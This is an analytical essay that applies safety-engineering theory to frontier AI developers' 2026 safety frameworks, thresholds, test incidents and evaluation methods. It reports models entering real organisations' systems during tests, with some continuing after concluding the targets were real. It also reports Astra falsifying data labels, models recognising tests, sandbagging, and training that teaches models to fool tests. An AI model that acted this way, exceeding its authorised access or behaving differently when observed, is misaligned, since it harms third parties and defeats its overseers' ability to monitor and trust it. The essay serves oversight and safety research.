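Suppose a model breaks into six of ten hardened systems, and an engineer has to restart it twice. Two careful assessors with the same logs could disagree about whether six is "many" and whether a restart is "human intervention". More testing wouldn't help, because they disagree about what the words mean. OpenAI could fix this by writing down a number. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the new framework better than its predecessor but "underspecified". It also criticised the rule attached to the thresholds,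 concluding that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI generally doesn't state how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has a threshold for automated research that looks more exact. It is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain, so achieving that in one year would double the normal rate.

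The baseline is hard to set because it is partly an estimate of how fast progress would have been without much help from AI. Suppose the gain in some year is 60-fold. An assessor who thinks human researchers would have managed ninefold puts the limit at 81 and concludes that the model hasn't crossed it, while one who thinks they would have managed sevenfold puts the limit at 49 and concludes that it has. Anthropic also compares the gain with the fastest sustained progress it observed before AI contributed much, but this would settle the dispute only if that rate were high enough to override the lower guess. Both assessors would still have to decide whether automation or simply more staff and hardware caused the gain.

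Anthropic admits much of this. It writes that it can't yet say in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and that different parties may have very different views of good risk assessment. Its experience with biology explains why. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these results don't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.

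This part of the problem looks like the boiler example. Nobody yet knows how to reliably infer from a test score what a person could do in a laboratory with the model's help. When Anthropic was in doubt, it put the safeguards in place, which is sensible when the measurement is imprecise.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached OpenAI's own Critical threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra Critical, making it the first model to get that label.

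Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers in training. It built a new set from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tested it on a browser and an operating system. The published evidence fits some parts of the definition better than others:

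| Part of the definition | What OpenAI published about Astra |
|---|---|
| Working zero-day exploits | Two zero-days used during the V8 tests, and exploits built from unknown flaws in the expert tests |
| All severity levels | Escape from a browser's sandbox, and full control of an operating system from an ordinary account |
| Many hardened, critical systems | One hardened browser and one hardened operating system, besides V8 |
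| No human intervention | A summary that Astra works "without a person guiding each step" |

An outsider can't conclude "many" from this evidence. OpenAI said it based its conclusion on the investigation as a whole, which its framework allows. Its summary of the definition's last part is also looser than the definition itself, since a person could intervene now and then without guiding each step. In this case, the looser wording made OpenAI more cautious, and it had already tightened its controls in August, when it only suspected that Astra had crossed the threshold.

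OpenAI's rule for a Critical model is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In practice, OpenAI paused some of the work and continued the rest under stricter controls. It released Astra on 3 September but limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Ordinary users could notice the safeguards too. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) explains that they may flag legitimate work as misuse, even work unrelated to cybersecurity, and that a flagged task stops if the customer is using OpenAI's programming interface.

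So the threshold changed what OpenAI did, but OpenAI had a lot of freedom in applying it. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, still described the revision as future work. Within a few weeks, while preparing to sell Astra, OpenAI therefore seems to have worked out what a Critical model required and judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough.

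Harm can also come from a model below the Critical line. In July, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, and no earlier model had been classed as Critical. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model responsible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. This supports Ziosi and colleagues' objection, because the danger depended on how OpenAI was running the model as well as on the model's ability.

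### When safety is one goal among several

Even a perfectly clear threshold would not help much if the company wanted something else more. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that safety is rarely an organisation's main goal. It replies to researchers who studied organisations with good safety records, such as US aircraft carriers, and found that their leaders prioritised both safety and performance and that everybody agreed on this.

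Dulac and colleagues point out that the researchers watched the carriers in peacetime, when the main purpose was to launch and land aircraft safely for training. In bad weather, the crew could cancel flights without losing much. In wartime, a carrier has other goals, and safety may no longer come first. Most organisations are more like the carrier at war, since they exist to sell products or do research, and the best way to do that often isn't the safest.

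Public agreement that safety comes first is a poor guide to what people do. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA gave its shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down to the launch of a part of the International Space Station. Managers said other goals mattered more than this deadline, but the screensaver reinforced the opposite message. An employee could reliably meet the deadline and make the shuttle less safe in the process.

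Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it, and safeguards have to make people keep to that decision under pressure. Simply putting safety first would not work, because NASA would then never launch anything. Dulac and colleagues add that agreement may weaken when a company has to choose between safe operation and its own survival.

### Anthropic's change to its commitment to pause

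Anthropic's early policy was an attempt at such a safeguard. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that its system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

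Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic now lists what it plans to do regardless of its rivals separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry list if its rivals don't. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. Every three to six months, it publishes a report on the risks of its models.

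Anthropic gave three reasons. The thresholds had proved ambiguous, which weakened its case that others should act. The political climate had moved against regulation. And some protections for the most capable models might be impossible for one company alone. For example, the think tank RAND had judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it said that this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

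These reasons rest on an argument about competition. If a careful developer pauses and the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Many critics saw the change as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reports that some outsiders now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless, and that many expect Anthropic to make some effort but not to do anything that would interfere much with its business.

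Anthropic is right that a goal is useless if no available action can achieve it. But the old promise could always be kept, because a company can stop training without help from its rivals. Anthropic objects that stopping might do no good. That may be true, but it is a reason to doubt the goal's value, not the company's ability to meet it.

The revision also made the trigger harder to observe. Under one new commitment, Anthropic will require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold. Unlike the old trigger, which depended on Anthropic's own models and safeguards, this one also depends on competitors' unreleased work.

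OpenAI may similarly relax its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival, and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Ziosi and colleagues warn that comparisons of this kind can let the total risk creep up unnoticed. A developer can meet the goal of being more protective than its rival even as both become less safe.

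Anthropic has some internal checks. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the risk assessment is adequate. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves. In Ashby's terms, those who enforce the target have a large part in setting it. Anthropic published four more versions of the policy between February and July 2026. Frequent revision is reasonable for a new technology, but it makes the company harder to hold to any particular limit.

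### How far developers meet the condition

Taken literally, Leveson's goal condition is easy for developers to meet, and some of their narrower goals also meet the stricter version. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company should train frontier models with no live internet access. Engineers can check whether a model can reach the internet, and OpenAI has its strongest models try to do so. The company also has a complete rule for alerts, under which staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. These are proper safety constraints, but neither specifies how capable a model may become before people can no longer supervise it.

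OpenAI's leaders addressed that question at the end of November or the start of December. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers adopt shared, adjustable limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They argued that even a well-behaved system could escape human control if people no longer understood what it could do. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing a limit. They did not say who would enforce this.

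They suggested basing the limits on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model gives each correct next piece of text a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. The figure depends on how a company divides the text. A model that gives a whole word a probability of one in 100 has a perplexity of 100 on that word. If the company splits the word in two and the model gives each half a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10, although the prediction is equally good. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

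Developers can't set limits like those in aviation because science does not yet have a good measure linking a model's ability to actual harm. Many of the other gaps could be closed without a better understanding of neural networks. OpenAI could define "many", Anthropic could publish its baseline before it needs one, and both could let somebody outside the company decide when a model has crossed a threshold. These changes would give the companies less room to change their minds when a limit becomes expensive.

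## The model condition and what developers can predict

Aviation's numerical limits work only because engineers have a process model good enough to calculate the risk. Leveson requires every controller to have a model of the process it controls, and Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to prove that every successful controller must have one. Their theorem is correct under its assumptions, but it is much narrower than the paper's title suggests and supports the model condition less than one might expect.

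### The good regulator theorem

Suppose a system can be in several states, each with a known probability. A regulator observes the state S and makes a response R, and together these determine the outcome Z. The regulator's rule gives the probability of each response in each state, so the response can be partly random.

Conant and Ashby judge a regulator by the entropy of the outcome, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), where p(z) is the probability of outcome z and the sum runs over all outcomes. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same and highest when all outcomes are equally likely.

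The theorem is that, among the regulators that minimize H(Z), the simplest always give the same response R to the same state S. "Simplest" means only that the regulator doesn't randomize where randomizing makes no difference to the outcome.

For a small example, let S and R each be 0, 1 or 2, let the three states be equally likely, and let Z = (R − S) mod 3. "Mod 3" means adding or subtracting 3 until the result is 0, 1 or 2, so if S is 2 and R is 0, the difference is −2 and Z is 1. Here are five possible rules (in the rules, too, 2 + 1 wraps round to 0):

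| Regulator's rule | Outcome | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Always play 0 | 0, 1 or 2, equally often | 1.58 |
| Toss a fair coin between S and S + 1 | 0 or 1, equally often | 1 |
| Play S three times in four, otherwise S + 1 | 0 three times in four, otherwise 1 | 0.81 |
| Always play S | Always 0 | 0 |
| Always play S + 1 | Always 1 | 0 |

The two rules that use chance illustrate the main idea of the proof. If a regulator's responses to the same state sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another, moving some probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one lowers the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to any one state must therefore all lead to the same outcome. If there are several such responses, the regulator can always use the same one, which makes its response a function of the state.

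The example doesn't need that last step, because the three responses to a state all lead to different outcomes. If we add a fourth response with the same effect as response 0, a regulator could choose randomly between the two whenever S is 0 and still hold the outcome steady. Conant and Ashby accept that such a regulator is just as successful without being a model in their sense, but they call it unnecessarily complex.

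The last row shows that entropy doesn't measure whether anyone wants the outcome. A regulator that always produces 1 scores as well as one that always produces 0, and a thermostat that held a bedroom at a steady 60 °C would score very well.

### What counts as a model

The best regulator in the example just repeats the number it receives. It has no memory, no representation of how the system changes, and no way to predict the next state. Conant and Ashby count it as a model because a mapping takes the system's states to its responses. Their definition would even include a regulator that received no information about the system. If the outcome depended on R alone, a regulator that always responded with 0 would be optimal, and it would count as a model because a constant function is a mapping.

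In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (2021) wrote that the paper might have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". He objected to the weak definition and to the proof's assumption that the regulator has perfect information about the state. Real controllers rely on sensors, which may reveal only part of it.

He repairs the theorem in two stages. First, he gives the regulator a sensor reading instead of the state, and replaces low entropy with high expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) as the goal. The simplest optimal regulator then responds only to the information the reading gives about the state. It behaves as if it had estimated the state and acted on the estimate, but it need not contain an estimate.

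In the second stage, the regulator receives information in two parts and has to store something from the first before it gets the second. Suppose an engineer going off shift wants to leave a colleague the shortest possible note. If the colleague will only have to decide whether to close one valve, the engineer can write "close it" or "leave it". If the colleague may face any of a hundred decisions about the plant, the note must contain everything the engineer learned about the plant's state from the readings, including how sure the engineer is.

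Wentworth proves that a regulator must really hold a model if it meets four conditions:

- It makes optimal decisions.
- It receives information at different times and has to keep the early part.
- It keeps as little as it can.
- The later information can present it with so many different decisions that any difference in its estimate of the state could matter.

Its memory is then equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the system's states. No company decides optimally or keeps the shortest possible notes, so the proof doesn't apply directly to AI developers. But they are in a similar position to the second engineer. Months after testing a model, a developer may have to decide whether to connect it to the internet, sell it to hospitals or withdraw it, and can't know in advance which of these decisions it will face.

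Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, take a different approach and prove a theorem that covers every regulator. They call a regulator good if there is some set of acceptable combinations of its state and its environment's state that the pair never leaves once inside. An observer can then interpret each state of the regulator as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that set. Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on at 20 °C and off at 22 °C. When the heating is on, we can treat the thermostat as believing that the room is no warmer than 22 °C, and when it is off, no colder than 20 °C. Virgo and colleagues prove that such beliefs are always consistent, in the sense that after each action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every state that the old belief and the reading leave possible.

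The beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the regulator, and they may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes, yet it counts as a good regulator with a model. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change with every clue and witness. Virgo and colleagues argue that any theorem of this kind has to allow for simple devices that regulate well without a model, but they don't conclude that designers should always start by building one. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani (2024) is more critical of the older results, including Conant and Ashby's. He argues that their definition of an internal model is so permissive that the results provide no evidence that an agent needs one.

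If a doorstop can meet the model condition, so can any AI developer, so it is more useful to ask what a company can predict. Conant and Ashby give a helpful example that doesn't depend on their theorem. A centre in a cow's brain increases heat production, but only after the cow's blood has cooled. Nerves in the cow's skin can also detect icy air, so its body starts to warm up before its blood cools. Conant and Ashby call the first response error-controlled and the second cause-controlled, and they show that error-controlled regulation can never remove all the variation. A developer that learns only from incidents can respond only after they happen. To act on causes instead, it needs to know which causes lead to which harms, and that requires a process model in the ordinary sense of "model".

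### What a developer would have to predict

Developers most need to make three predictions. Before training a model, they need to predict what it will be able to do, because safeguards and security take time to build. They also need to predict how the finished model will behave in situations nobody has tested, and what else will change when they retrain it to fix a fault.

Developers can predict an untrained model's perplexity fairly well. This measure of text prediction, which OpenAI's leaders proposed for their limits, usually falls smoothly as the amount of computing grows, so a company can train several small models and extrapolate to a large one. But to predict harm, the company needs to know which tasks the model will be able to complete, and a smooth fall in perplexity can produce a jump in what the model can do.

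In a hypothetical task with 50 steps, all of which have to go right, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time succeeds about once in 200 attempts. At 99 per cent per step it succeeds about 61 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent about 95 per cent. A company that tested only the first model might reasonably conclude that the task was out of reach, and the next model would do it more often than not. This calculation requires knowing the number of steps and the success rate, but for a real task such as breaking into a hardened server, nobody knows in advance how many steps there are, which are hard, or how often the model will recover from a mistake.

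MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* calls predicting capabilities before development "borderline impossible". Its author, who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil and now favours an international ban on superintelligence, contrasts AI companies with refineries, where engineers have decades of accident data and detailed causal models. The article is an opinion piece with no record of forecasts to support its claim, which is probably too strong for general trends but fits OpenAI's experience in 2026 better. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical only after testing the model itself, and it had underestimated the model behind the Hugging Face break-in even though that model was already running.

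A developer can try to make up for the lack of a theory of model behaviour by running many tests. If a model misbehaves with probability p on each task, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that misbehaves on 3 in 1,000 tasks has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 1,000 tests, so a developer whose model passes them all can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000. If customers then give the model a million similar tasks a day, it could still misbehave on almost 3,000 of them.

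This calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the tasks the model will meet. If a company tests agents one at a time and then releases thousands that can talk to each other, it has not sampled the new situation, and the formula gives no limit for it, however many tests the company ran. The same is true if the model can tell a test from real use. OpenAI's finding that Astra never tried to get around an automated reviewer is evidence about how the model behaves with similar reviewers in similar tests. Applying the finding to other situations requires a theory of why the model behaved as it did.

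The third prediction is about a repair's side effects. Training adjusts many weights at once, and a developer can measure the result only on the tests it reruns. MIRI's piece borrows a distinction from reliability engineering between evident failures, like a flat tyre on a moving car, and hidden ones, like a flat spare in the boot. If researchers catch a model deceiving them in a test and train it until it passes, they reward honesty, but they also reward getting better at fooling the test. A better score could come from either, and if the model has learned to fool the test, the training has turned an evident failure into a hidden one. The piece gives no figures for how often this happens. Researchers have to rely on the score because they can't predict what a given round of training will do to a model.

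### How much knowledge high reliability needs

Developers sometimes look to aircraft carriers or air traffic control as examples of how to run a dangerous operation safely. Dulac and colleagues point out that, according to researchers who studied those organisations, the people in them had "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". They argue that standard safety methods can lower the risk fairly easily when people know that much. A developer that copies a carrier's drills and reporting habits without comparable technical knowledge should not expect the same results.

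Their example of an organisation without such knowledge is the space shuttle programme. Engineers knew for two decades that foam broke off the external tank during launch, but every attempt to fix the problem failed because they did not fully understand it. The shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, some with backups. At any time, over 3,000 waivers allowed NASA to fly with potential problems unresolved. The programme had good physics and excellent engineers, but its uncertainty still contributed to the loss of two crews.

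AI developers seem closer to the shuttle programme than to the carrier, and in one respect they are worse off. Engineers who build something that has to work the first time start with an exact statement of what it should do. For example, a sensor for a space probe must report a certain quantity every so many milliseconds, within a set margin of error and across a set range of heat and radiation. The engineers work out why the design should achieve this, then compare test results with their calculations, so a surprising result reveals a gap in their understanding. No laboratory can reproduce all the conditions near the sun, but engineers can test for heat and radiation separately and trust the combination because they understand both.

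Such a statement is much harder to write for a very capable AI. Suppose a company wanted an AI that could found and run new businesses. Its value would come from doing things nobody had thought of, so nobody could list in advance what it should do on a given day. The company could still say that the AI's motives should be good, but researchers don't have a theory of motives that would let them compare a test result with a calculation. On this view, a developer would need at least the methods of high-reliability engineering for such a system, and developers currently lack the understanding those methods require.

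Some Manhattan Project scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to MIRI's piece, the physicist Arthur Compton decided that he would leave the project if the chance was higher than 3 in a million, and the scientists knew enough physics to calculate the answer before testing a bomb. For AI, the piece uses a 2023 survey in which the median expert put the chance of human extinction at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Five per cent is more than 16,000 times Compton's limit, but a survey is a very different kind of evidence from a calculation. It matters more that AI researchers had to use a survey, because they lacked a theory that would let them calculate the risk.

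One reply to this argument is that a company only needs to specify what an AI must not do, rather than everything it should do. Leveson's safety constraints and the law both work this way. This makes the specification much shorter, but somebody still has to predict whether the AI will stay within it. "Obey the law" is no easier to test in unfamiliar situations than "run the business well".

A more modest but worthwhile approach is to aim for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as refusing a certain kind of request 99.99 per cent of the time. But reliability under controlled conditions may not carry over to other conditions, and language models still behave strangely when users give them odd enough inputs. Narrow reliability is therefore most useful to a developer that can control the conditions in which the model is used.

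Others hope to build a reliable whole from unreliable parts, as engineers do with large computer systems. If each of two monitors misses one bad action in 100, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only one in 10,000. If both are copies of the same model with the same blind spot, they still miss one in 100. Dulac and colleagues rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, partly because extra safety devices add complexity. In 1966, part of the core of the Fermi reactor in Michigan melted after a piece of zirconium, added as a safety feature, broke off and blocked the coolant.

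Dulac and colleagues also make the best case for partial models. A shipbuilder doesn't have to predict every way a ship could sink to provide lifeboats. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers made it simple enough to understand. They divided the sky into sectors with few interactions between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. So one can simplify the process to fit the model instead of improving the model. A developer can do this by keeping an agent within one code repository, limiting how fast it works, and preventing it from communicating with other agents.

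Dulac and colleagues think simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. This is less obvious for AI agents, because customers want them for their range and speed. Still, many useful tasks don't need an unrestricted agent, and for those a company can make up for some of what it doesn't know by choosing a simpler design. A company that wants to release an unrestricted agent doesn't have that option, and needs predictions that nobody yet knows how to make.

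### False beliefs about a test

Some of the false predictions of 2026 had a more ordinary cause, misconfigured test machines. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes how its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. The models were supposed to search for hidden data on a fictional company's network. The prompt stated that they had no internet access, but the misconfigured machines were online. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment, knew that the machines were online.

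Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, dates the earliest incident to April. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached Hugging Face by exploiting an unknown flaw, and Anthropic began to check its records. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, found all three incidents the next day, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. Two of the organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

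Anthropic was wrong about its own test environment for at least twelve weeks, and then took about a day to discover the consequences. The captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* similarly thought, wrongly, that his ship's doors were shut. In both cases the facts were simple, and anyone who looked could have found them.

Checking the conditions that safety depends on is often much easier than searching for signs that something has already gone wrong. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, and the three incidents involved six of them, or about one in 23,500. A random check of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including one of the six. But an engineer who tried to open an outside web page from a test machine would have found the fault within a minute.

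The company passed its false belief on to its models. Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations* quotes Anthropic as saying that in most cases the models acted "while holding a false belief about whether the environment was real". Anthropic found no evidence that any model was pursuing its own goal. Hamit reports that the company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which would be a fault in what the models were trying to do.

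This explains how the models reached the internet, but not everything they did there. Claude Opus 4.7, which accounted for four of the six runs, concluded that it was probably dealing with a real company and carried on. Help Net Security reports that in two of those runs, the model wrongly decided that the testers had included the company on purpose. An internal research model also worked out that its target was real and unrelated to the exercise, but it stopped. The third model, Mythos 5, affected 15 real systems. The exercises differed and there were only a few runs, so it is unclear whether the research model was generally more careful or just had clearer clues.

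Anthropic planned to monitor its test records more closely and to check its partners' infrastructure more strictly. Both the gap and the remedies were ordinary, but the problem extended beyond three cases and beyond one company. On 10 September, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case of a Claude model entering somebody else's systems without permission. Meta in August and Google in September also disclosed tests in which a faulty set-up had let models reach real organisations.

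Correct network settings would almost certainly have prevented the three incidents that Anthropic described in July, but the company would still not have known which of its models would stop after discovering that a target was real. Anthropic could do without knowing this as long as its tests were properly isolated, but it will need to know it for any model meant to work on the open internet.

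## The observability condition and the state of a model

A developer can copy a model's weights, look up any of them, and run the model on the same text as often as it likes. It can also record the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes from its input. Refinery operators don't have such a complete record of their plant. Yet a developer with all these numbers may be unable to tell whether the model would deceive a customer next week.

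The developer already has the model's state as control theorists define it, because the weights and the text so far, together with any later text, fix the probability of every word the model might produce. But Leveson's condition requires a controller to ascertain the state, not just store it. The captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* needed to know whether his ship's doors were shut. A developer is like a captain who has an exact list of where every atom in the ship is but can't work out from it whether the doors are shut.

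### A missing sensor or a missing theory

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that AI safety researchers should make more use of control theory, and describes the states of the training process and of a model's internal representations as "only partially observable". That sounds wrong for numbers that the company's engineers can look up, but one of Perrier's simplified examples helps to explain it. Let w be the list of weights, and let y be a measure of the model's behaviour, such as how toxic its answers are. Then

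y = c·w + v

where v is random noise and c lists how much each weight contributes. If w = (2, −1, 3) and c = (1, 0, 2), then y is 8, give or take the noise. Perrier assumes that the developer knows c. For a real model nobody does, and no single list would work anyway, because the effect of one weight depends on the other weights and on the input. Without c, measuring w to the last decimal place reveals nothing about y.

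On this view, the developer falls short on the model condition. The readings are complete, but the developer lacks a process model for making predictions from them. Similarly, early boiler engineers could not have used even a perfect pressure gauge to predict when corroded iron was about to give way.

People often measure things they don't understand. Thermometers gave useful readings long before physicists knew what heat was. If an instrument reliably distinguished models that deceive from models that don't, a developer could use it without knowing how a network produces deception. The developer's problem would then be one of observation, and a better sensor would fix it.

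The problem with this second answer is calibration. Thermometer makers could calibrate against melting ice and boiling water, but the makers of a deception detector need some models that certainly deceive and some that certainly don't. They can train a model to deceive, though it may differ internally from one that learned to deceive by accident. They have no models that certainly don't deceive, because ruling out deception is what the detector is for. The lack of understanding is therefore the deeper problem, but researchers can still build sensors and check them against one another before they have a full theory.

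Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes the company's measurements of alignment as relatively surface-level, good enough for chatbots but not for future systems in high-stakes settings. Anthropic's researchers want to know whether a model's outputs are harmless and whether the model arrives at them "for the right reason". Developers can look for the reason in the model's behaviour during tests, in its chain of thought, or in its activations.

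### Behavioural tests and evaluation awareness

A behavioural test puts a model in a situation where it could misbehave and records what it does. This requires no theory of how the model works internally, but the result is a poor guide to real use if the model recognises the test and behaves well only during it. A model that recognises the test might instead behave worse than usual, because its actions in a simulation have no real consequences. In a test of ability, it might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI has acknowledged that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests.

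Researchers can measure this awareness by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it came from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues made the first systematic attempt in 2025, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of the nine models Needham's team tested reached an AUROC of 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gets 0.5 and ranking every pair correctly gets 1.

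Li and colleagues then ran their own version on newer models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five yes-or-no questions about a transcript. If four out of five answers indicated a test, the transcript received a score of 0.8. The twelve models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

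The 0.83 from 2025 and the 0.89 from 2026 are not comparable, because the transcripts and the questions changed. The rise within each family is better evidence because those models all went through the same procedure, although the test transcripts came from each model's own runs and therefore differed. Li and colleagues found two ways such figures can mislead. First, questions that work well for one model can work badly for another, and a fixed set of questions understated some models' awareness by up to 0.08. Second, the models were reacting partly to writing style. In one experiment, the identity of the model that had written a real-use transcript explained about 11 per cent of the variation in scores, and every judge found the transcripts of Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. A model might therefore look good at spotting tests because it recognises which model wrote the transcript.

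These figures show that models can tell a test from real use when asked. Their chains of thought offer some evidence about whether they also consider the question unprompted. According to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being tested in up to a third of its runs in one set of tests. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. These rates are lower bounds, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

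OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo spent three days testing a nearly finished version of Astra. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Across Apollo's tests, however, Astra wrote about being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high setting of reasoning effort and in 50.6 per cent at the highest. GPT-5.5 had done so in 27.7 per cent at the high setting. Because Astra showed so much awareness of being evaluated and the testing time was so short, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

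One way to reduce the problem is to make a test resemble real work. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra and Sol produce the next turn of each conversation, while another model simulated the replies from the tools. Its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. The simulation was good but imperfect. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of the tasks and Sol's in 2.8 per cent, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original conversations, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI counted only the tasks in which neither model had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. This is stronger evidence than Apollo's labelling test, although OpenAI could not exclude tasks in which a model recognised the test without writing that down.

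Bad results can be just as hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a fully simulated environment. Astra targeted systems outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade internet access more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly pointed out errors in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly identifies the targets as fake, the 60 runs are much weaker evidence that it would attack a real company. But the institute also noted that models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting against real systems.

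### The chain of thought as a sensor

Reading a model's chain of thought seems to be a direct way to answer such questions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, explains why this might work and why it might stop working. Its argument is based on the Transformer, the architecture of nearly all frontier models.

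A Transformer handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a fixed number of layers. Information moves from earlier layers to later ones, and it can get from a late layer back to an early one only if the model writes a token and then reads it. If a model has 100 layers and can do one step of reasoning per layer, a problem that takes 1,000 steps in a row needs at least ten passes, so the model has to write down intermediate results. Because models learn from human writing, people can usually understand these results.

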